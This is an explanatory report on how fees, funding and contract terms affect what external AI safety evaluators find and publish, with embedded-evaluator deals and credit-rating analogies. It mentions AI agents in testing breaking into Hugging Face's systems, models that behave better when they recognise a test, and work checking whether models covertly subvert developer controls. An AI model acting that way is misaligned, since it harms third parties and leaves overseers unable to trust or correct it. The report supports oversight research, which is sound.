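# Paying for AI Safety Evaluations: How Reward Schemes Shape What External Evaluators Find and Report

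## What is bought when a safety evaluation is paid for, and why is it hard to buy?

In an external safety evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI system test the system or check the company's safety claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of the most capable models have used external evaluators for several years, and regulators have begun to require these evaluations. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

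The buyer of a safety evaluation receives a report. If the report describes a flaw, the buyer can usually reproduce it and judge how bad it is. If the report is clean, meaning that the evaluator found no serious flaw, the buyer cannot tell from the report alone whether the system is safe or the evaluator did not look very hard.

### What external evaluators do

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help a novice work with a pathogen. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups tested GPT-5 in cybersecurity and biosafety, with and without its safety mitigations, to find out what the underlying model could do. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks.

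Other evaluators attack a model's safeguards, trying to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. This practice is known as red-teaming. Rephrasing a request or splitting a harmful task into small steps is sometimes enough. The success rate of such attacks has been falling but is still relatively high, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

An evaluator may also review the developer's own argument that a model is safe instead of building a separate one. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work it was given, and Anthropic let METR read the unredacted text. OpenAI asked for a similar review when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the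 infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI had outsiders criticise the method and published which of their recommendations it adopted and why it declined the rest.

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or a company. It reserves "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance, and says that frontier AI auditing in this full sense does not exist yet. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classes evaluators as first party (in-house), second party (contracted) or third party (independent). Under that scheme, many organisations that developers call "third-party" are second-party, because they work under contract to the company they examine. "External evaluator"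 is the safer term because it leaves open how independent the evaluator is.

Developers use evaluation results to fix models and decide when to release them. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government AI institutes that found safety problems, which the developers addressed before release. They also list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. These groups have few other ways of finding out, and most see only what the developer or the evaluator publishes.

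### Hidden effort and hidden information

Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. When their interests differ and the principal cannot fully observe the agent, a rational agent may end up "cutting corners" (*Teaming Up with AI*, 2026), because it makes the effort while the principal gets most of the benefit. This is called moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from adverse selection, in which the agent knows something about itself before the work begins that the principal does not.

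Safety evaluation has both problems. The effort that matters most is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. An evaluator can type in some standard prompts and record the answers, or it can spend weeks building software tools around the model, fine-tuning it and trying again after each failure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed measured capability much more than differences between model versions did. A buyer who sees only the final score can't tell how much elicitation went into it.

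Hidden information causes problems before the evaluation begins. Red-teaming depends on skill, and a buyer who cannot recognise skill will offer a price that suits the average evaluator. The best evaluators may then decline the work, just as owners of good used cars may decline to sell when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. The developer also knows things that outsiders don't, including how it trained the model and what went wrong during training. Brundage and colleagues warn that a careless developer can make much the same safety claims as a responsible one at lower expense.

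*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) shows the limits of paying an agent by results and leaving it to choose its own effort. In the paper's model, an agent provides a service and decides, unseen by the principal, whether to take a costly safety step. If it skips the step, harm follows with probability α, and the principal then pays nothing. If no harm occurs, the agent receives a share of the reward its work generates.

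An agent that skips the safety step saves its cost, κ, but risks losing its pay with probability α. The agent's pay can never exceed the whole reward, R, so the most it can expect to lose is αR. If αR is smaller than κ, no share of the reward makes the step worthwhile for the agent. For example, if the step costs $100,000 and the project is worth $1 million, the principal has to inspect the work unless skipping the step leads to harm at least 10% of the time. The result applies only to payments proportional to the reward, and it was developed for technology platforms rather than evaluators. But the difficulty carries over to safety evaluations, because the disasters that evaluators look for are supposed to be rare, and payment by results is a weak incentive when harm is rare.

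*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a job closer to the evaluator's, in which a person checks an AI system's output. The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the checker misses it. Checkers who put in more effort are more likely to catch mistakes, but they find that effort burdensome. The paper builds on an earlier result by Bastani and Cachon that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of keeping the checker attentive can grow rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate. Careful checking may therefore be hardest to buy for systems that rarely fail.

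### A worked example

Suppose a buyer pays for an evaluation of a model that has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. Careful work has a 60% chance of detecting such a flaw and careless work has a 10% chance, but careful work costs the evaluator $100,000 more. Assume that evaluators never raise false alarms.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 200 are flawed. Careful evaluators find 120 of the flawed models and miss 80. They issue 880 clean reports, 800 on sound models and 80 on flawed ones, so a model with a clean report still has about a 9% chance of being flawed. Careless evaluators find 20 of the flawed models and miss 180. They issue 980 clean reports, 180 of them on flawed models, so the chance of a flaw after a clean report is about 18%, only slightly below the 20% chance before the evaluation.

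| | Careful work | Careless work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a flaw that exists | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the report is clean | 88% | 98% |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 9.1% | 18.4% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general version. A clean result multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the probability that the procedure produces a harmful result from an unsafe model and q₀ is the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. In the example, q₀ is zero and the odds start at 1 to 4. Careful work multiplies those odds by 0.4, and careless work multiplies them by 0.9.

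For a buyer who thinks careful and careless work equally likely, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is about 14%. The buyer learns almost nothing about the evaluator, since the probability that the work was careless rises only from 50% to 53%. A track record helps, but the evidence accumulates slowly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. With the example's numbers, an evaluator that did fifteen jobs carelessly would have a 74% chance of finding no flaws, and one that did all fifteen carefully would still have a 15% chance.

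Careful work may still be well worth buying. It raises the chance of finding a flaw from 2% to 12% per evaluation, so each additional flaw found costs $1 million. Anyone who would lose more than that from an undetected flaw should want careful work, but it is hard for them to tell whether they got it.

The detection rate can, in principle, be estimated. Kaur proposes a positive control: run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and count how often it succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the rate, and without it a reader cannot judge how much a clean result means. Kaur works at the research arm of a security company, but the arithmetic is easy to check. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answer is strong evidence against a harm rate of one in a hundred, because a model with that rate would produce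 such a run only 0.5% of the time. It is weak evidence against a rate of one in a thousand, because a model with that rate would pass 59% of the time.

Even a measured detection rate can mislead. If the target model recognises the test, it may behave better than it otherwise would, and the procedure then detects less in it than in the reference model.

A low detection rate need not be the evaluator's fault either, because the developer decides what the evaluator can see and for how long. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside researchers who investigated had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues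 that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer, and so had an interest in saying this. The point about timing still holds, because an evaluator that sees only the finished model cannot observe what happened months earlier, however hard it works or however much it is paid.

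### Two principals

In practice, an external evaluator has two principals, the developer and the public. The developer commissions the work, supplies the model and usually signs the contract. The public relies on the result, directly or through regulators and insurers, but is not a party to the contract and often cannot see its terms.

Neither the developer nor the public wants a dangerous flaw to surface after release, and a developer that learns of one early can fix it cheaply. But a developer also has a launch date and competitors, and it may want a report for reassurance as much as for information. In the worked example, careless work produces a clean report 98% of the time, compared with 88% for careful work. It also costs less, and outside readers cannot see the difference. A developer that only wants a clean report to show to others therefore does better with careless work. The public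 should prefer careful work, as should a developer that wants to find its flaws.

The same developer can want a searching report in private and a comforting one in public, and contracts allow for this. According to excerpts OpenAI has published, its agreements require assessors to submit their publications for written approval, which OpenAI says is for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and wrote the public version only after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. This doesn't prove that a company suppressed a finding, but it does mean that one principal can limit what the other learns.

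There is a case for some privacy. When the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability, a software industry group warned that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) took the worry seriously but still judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough. It called disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical. That seems right, because a reader who knows what the evaluator tried can at least guess at the detection rate, as the worked example shows.

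Readers may also expect too much of an evaluation. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap," in which the public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud, while the auditor's mandate is more modest. Readers can make the same mistake with a clean AI evaluation, whose author may mean only that a few people with limited access found nothing in the time they had.

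### Ways of paying

Buyers have several forms of payment to choose from, and many arrangements combine them.

- A fixed fee is an agreed sum for an agreed piece of work, whatever the evaluator finds.
- An hourly rate pays for the time the evaluator records.
- A bounty goes to anyone who reports a valid flaw, often with more money for a more serious one.
- A prize rewards the best entries in a contest, or the first to reach a stated goal, and leaves the other entrants with nothing.
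- An accuracy bonus pays extra when later events or checks bear out the evaluator's judgement.
- A clawback obliges the evaluator to return money if a flaw it missed comes to light.
- A grant from a foundation or a government supports an evaluator's work without a purchase by the developer.
- Payment in kind consists of model access and computing credits.

Payment in kind is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, but developers give it access and tokens (credits for running models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI offers its assessors direct payment, subsidised model use or both, and states that no payment depends on the results. That rule removes any bonus for a clean report, but also any bonus for finding a flaw. In the worked example, an evaluator on these terms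 earns the same fee whether or not it finds a flaw, and keeps an extra $100,000 if it is careless.

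## Who pays external evaluators today, and on what terms?

Developers carry out most of the published safety evaluations of their own models, and a small set of funders supports much of the outside work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. It matched every evaluation cited there to the organisation that performed it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per system card.

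Different developers use the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators receive funding from developers they help evaluate. Foundations, companies and governments all contribute, but the funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be by chance. An evaluator that loses one of these funders may have few alternatives.

The mapping covers only what developers, evaluators and funders choose to disclose. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a two-month investigation, so the 68% does not show how much of the work or spending was internal.

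### Evaluators that refuse fees or ask only for costs

METR's funding comes mainly from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. A technical-assistance contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

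METR calls the free tokens it gets from developers significant, but its funding page doesn't give their dollar value, so outsiders cannot compare them with its cash income. If a developer withdrew its tokens, this would disrupt METR's research as well as the evaluation of that developer's models. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with developers even though it never bills them.

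METR's cash funding has grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The figures are not strictly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. Still, they suggest that a well-known evaluator can raise a substantial budget without charging the companies it examines. METR remains small, with fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands.

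METR has also published unwelcome findings. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, so this is at least one case in which free access did not lead to a favourable verdict. A single review cannot show how METR would have behaved had Anthropic paid for it.

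SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It states in every public report whether it took money, and it refuses any funding that depends on the results.

Covering costs can give an evaluator a different incentive from a fixed fee. If the developer reimburses only what the evaluator spends, the careless evaluator in the worked example can claim $100,000 less, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. It also gains nothing by finding a flaw. If the two sides instead agree on a cost estimate beforehand and never revise it, the payment works like a fixed fee.

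### The AEF-1 standard

SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and sensitive information. SecureBio has published an account of how it meets each part.

SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, because a determined user may find a way around both. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge something important, it tells readers.

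SecureBio does not let AI developers have organisational or financial control over its work, and it discloses other interests that bear on an assessment. It chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and text of its public reports. Developers see those reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

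SecureBio has added some rules to protect its tests from its clients. It keeps one set of tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on tasks that others have seen. A large gap would suggest that the model was trained on the shared tasks. SecureBio also reports only summary statistics, so that a developer cannot work out which tasks its model failed and train it on those. Its contracts also forbid such training.

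These rules are sensible, but the evaluators who must follow them also wrote them, and most concern independence rather than effort. An evaluator could refuse contingent money, disclose every grant and still spend only an afternoon on elicitation. The best protection against that is the duty to disclose which tools and settings the evaluator used. A specialist may recognise a weak attempt from this description, but a minister or an insurer probably won't.

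### What developers offer

OpenAI's November 2025 policy rules out payment that depends on results and commits the company to offering compensation to every outside assessor. OpenAI says that some decline but does not name them. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, a security company that assessed GPT-5, are among the assessors whose work OpenAI approved for publication. METR took no fee, but OpenAI does not say in its statement whether the other two did.

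The excerpts OpenAI has published from its contracts help explain the silence about fees. They class the agreement's terms and the work the assessor produces under it as confidential, so an assessor bound by that wording could not publish its fee without OpenAI's consent. Any research use the assessor makes of the work must be non-commercial. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

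OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. SecureBio, which has tested several OpenAI models before release, says it discloses its funding in all its public reports, so at least some assessors can reveal whether they took money. Revealing the amount would tell readers more, because they would expect less from a $20,000 evaluation than from a $500,000 one.

Developers also pay outsiders to build tests. In July 2024 Anthropic announced a programme to fund third-party benchmarks, as Tarantola reported in *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. It sought tests of dangerous capabilities and of resistance to misuse, including tens of thousands of new questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students. Anthropic said demand for good evaluations was outpacing supply, which was a fair reason to fund them. But a developer that chooses which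 proposals to fund influences what the field measures, even if someone else runs the tests.

### Governments and investors

The United States and Britain have government institutes that test AI models. OpenAI works with both under voluntary agreements, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The British institute is also a donor to METR, another external evaluator.

The work of the American institute, CAISI, shows why persistence matters. Its team found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. At first the team believed that OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past the protections in about half of its attempts. This attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and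 impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. If the team had stopped earlier, it would have reported the two vulnerabilities as harmless. OpenAI published this account as an example of a successful partnership, so the case may not be typical of government testing.

A publicly funded institute can operate without a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's cooperation, because either side can leave a voluntary agreement.

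Private investors have also begun to fund evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, according to CNBC. Investors can support an evaluator through its early years, but they expect a return, which must eventually come from customers, most obviously AI developers.

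### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, but neither had settled who would pay the evaluators.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement six days later. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund this work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic's share, at least $200 million a year, would be nearly three times what METR raised in its record six months, although the money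 is meant to build evaluation capacity and not just pay for tests.

Anthropic presented direct payment of evaluators as a stopgap and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Until then, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported. Anthropic was already talking to METR about a pilot that METR would pay for itself.

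Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI and has a separate commercial partnership with Anthropic. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore endanger Accenture's income from that partnership as well as from the evaluation work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept rewards that depend on their findings. These conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, but Accenture's partnership with Anthropic makes the condition on other business difficult for Faculty to meet.

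Accenture is a large company with many clients, so no single developer is likely to account for most of its revenue. The deal is also non-exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic will bring in other evaluators and Accenture will work with other developers. Working with other developers makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on AI developers as a group.

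METR's arrangement followed on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

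Anthropic set out three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The tier's terms are hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rule that developers may not suppress unfavourable results, because a company whose approval is required can delay or refuse a report for any reason. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

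By mid-October, METR, which paid for its own work, had the widest access and the most freedom to publish. Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were at an early stage and came with more limited rights. METR's funding may not explain the difference, since it had worked with Anthropic before. But an evaluator with its own money can walk away from bad terms, and the bargaining had been hard. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

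Although METR is financially independent, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rules on donations address the concern that Anthropic pays it, but not the concern that people who move in the same circles may judge one another kindly. To limit some of these conflicts, the team inside Anthropic works separately from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

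### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the first report, in the *Wall Street Journal*, whose sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further. In a public statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders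 said an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond the researchers' own account. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers say the reasons OpenAI gave for dismissing them were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three also warned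 that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

In these statements, OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, and an outsider cannot check either side's version. The dispute still matters to evaluators because an embedded evaluator learns much of what it knows from employees, who can point it to a worrying experiment or explain a strange log. If OpenAI's account is right, its staff need clear rules about what they may tell an evaluator, but if the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs for helping one. Employees who are unsure which account to believe have good reason to say less, and an evaluator will then find less, however much it is paid.

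### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the agreements also support OpenAI's commitments under September's voluntary White House accord, in which it promised independent assessments of its safety controls.

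| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
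| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire also publishes what it learns |

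Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is the best documented arrangement. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may explain publicly how its access limited its conclusions.

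Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain what difference it makes. Apollo can therefore use an employee's tip to decide what to investigate, even if it cannot publish the tip.

OpenAI must approve employees for these discussions beforehand. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. She thought only two of the four could talk to employees at all.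 Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Korbak said OpenAI was now quietly abandoning that promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. This gives a developer considerable influence even without payment, because it can reject a researcher it finds difficult, and the published report may not mention the rejection.

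The narrow scope of the work may matter as much as the restrictions on access. In a September document, OpenAI said it wanted outside assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages the risks of a given activity adequately, and to check whether its teams had followed the conditions in them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). But thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four November projects tests whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer one for early 2027.

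These investigations are useful, and OpenAI has let outsiders examine training data and unreleased models that few people outside the company see. But the investigations are closer to commissioned projects than to the free-ranging inspection that Altman's promise suggested. A clean report from any of them would support a claim about the run or tests that the evaluator examined, but it would provide little evidence about the rest of the company.

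Much less is public about payment. Neither Mother Jones nor Boise State Public Radio reported any fees. METR takes no fees, and OpenAI would have offered to pay the other three under its 2025 policy. OpenAI's protocols for the November projects also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These are sensible because an evaluator may have a larger financial interest than its fee. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A ban on fees that depend on results does not cover that kind of interest.

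## Does an evaluator go easier on the company that pays it?

An evaluator can favour a client without being bribed, simply because it wants the client's next contract. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that outside evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. Bans like OpenAI's and SecureBio's on fees that depend on results do not solve this client-pays problem, because the reward for leniency comes with the next contract.

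Evaluators who favour a paying client may still think of themselves as honest. An evaluation involves many judgement calls, such as whether to spend another week on elicitation or whether a strange result is serious enough for the summary. Someone who hopes to keep the client can decide each one in the client's favour without writing anything false. Individual staff may also have their own interests. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators recruit from AI companies, whose former employees often hold shares they cannot sell for some time, and that an evaluator's staff may later want jobs at a company they examined.

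### The price of an adverse report

Suppose an evaluator would earn $1 million in future profit if a developer kept hiring it. The chance of renewal is 90% after a clean report and 50% after an adverse one. An honest adverse report therefore lowers the evaluator's expected future profit by $400,000, from $900,000 to $500,000.

That penalty also discourages careful work before there is anything to report. In the earlier worked example, careful evaluators found a flaw in 12% of models and careless ones in 2%, so careful work produces ten more adverse reports per hundred evaluations. At $400,000 per report, this adds an average of $40,000 to the cost of each careful evaluation, on top of the $100,000 for the work itself. An evaluator can respond to this incentive by stopping its search sooner, without hiding any findings, so a whistleblower would have no suppressed result to expose.

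Concern for its reputation gives an evaluator a reason to report honestly, since it may lose other clients, donors and staff if it is known to have softened a report. If there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out, honesty is more profitable only if the evaluator would lose more than $4 million elsewhere when it does. If the chance is 50%, the loss only has to exceed $800,000. An honest adverse report may also attract new clients or donors, and the more they are worth to the evaluator, the smaller that loss has to be.

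Four million dollars is a lot for a small evaluator to lose. If every client were worth $1 million, the evaluator would have to stand to lose more than four other clients for the threat of exposure to deter leniency, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The chance of exposure may also be low. Even when a missed flaw surfaces, it is weak evidence of leniency, because careful evaluators in the example miss 40% of flaws and careless ones miss 90%. An observer who had thought careful and careless work equally likely would now put the chance of carelessness at 69%. A client might then suspect carelessness but could still reasonably decide that the evaluator had been unlucky.

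### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A developer can choose a more accommodating evaluator instead of pressuring the one it has, which accountants call audit shopping. It might pick an evaluator known for light elicitation, or commission several evaluations and publish the one it likes best.

Shopping among evaluators distorts the public record even if every evaluator is careful and honest. Suppose three evaluators test a flawed model, and each has an independent 40% chance of missing the flaw. The chance that at least one misses it is 78%, so a developer that publishes only the most favourable report can show a clean one for most flawed models. Readers who don't know about the other two evaluations will trust that report too much.

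In practice, evaluators' errors are probably correlated, since many evaluators use similar methods and the hardest flaws are difficult for all of them to find. Shopping among honest evaluators would therefore be less effective, but a developer could still choose an evaluator it already knows is lenient.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors, who wanted accurate ratings, used to pay the agencies, but the large agencies later began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made this change in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

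S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings four years after Moody's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

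The average increase was about 20% of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The client-pays problem predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain as a general change in S&P's standards.

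Still, a higher rating can be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that the agencies' ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. Accuracy may have improved because a company that pays for a rating has reason to give the agency better information. An AI evaluator's findings might also become more accurate if a paying developer gave it more access.

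Defenders of the system also point to its record in the 2008 financial crisis. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) reports that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage products at the centre of the crisis. This shows that the ratings contained information about default risk, but they could still have been too high or too low, since an agency could move every security up a grade and still rank them correctly.

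Charging investors doesn't guarantee neutrality either. The draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a high-yielding bond gets a good rating. Evaluators of AI systems could face similar pressure from insurers or business customers if a clean report became a condition for using a model.

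### Emissions tests and the pull of repeat business

In New York, licensed private garages run the state's vehicle emissions tests. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete for customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A garage that keeps a car owner happy may also get the owner's repair work, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year.

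*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, conducted at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after adjustments for the car's age, mileage, model and neighbourhood. About 7% of cars failed, so the smaller figure is equivalent to roughly one in a hundred failing cars passing instead for each extra rival.

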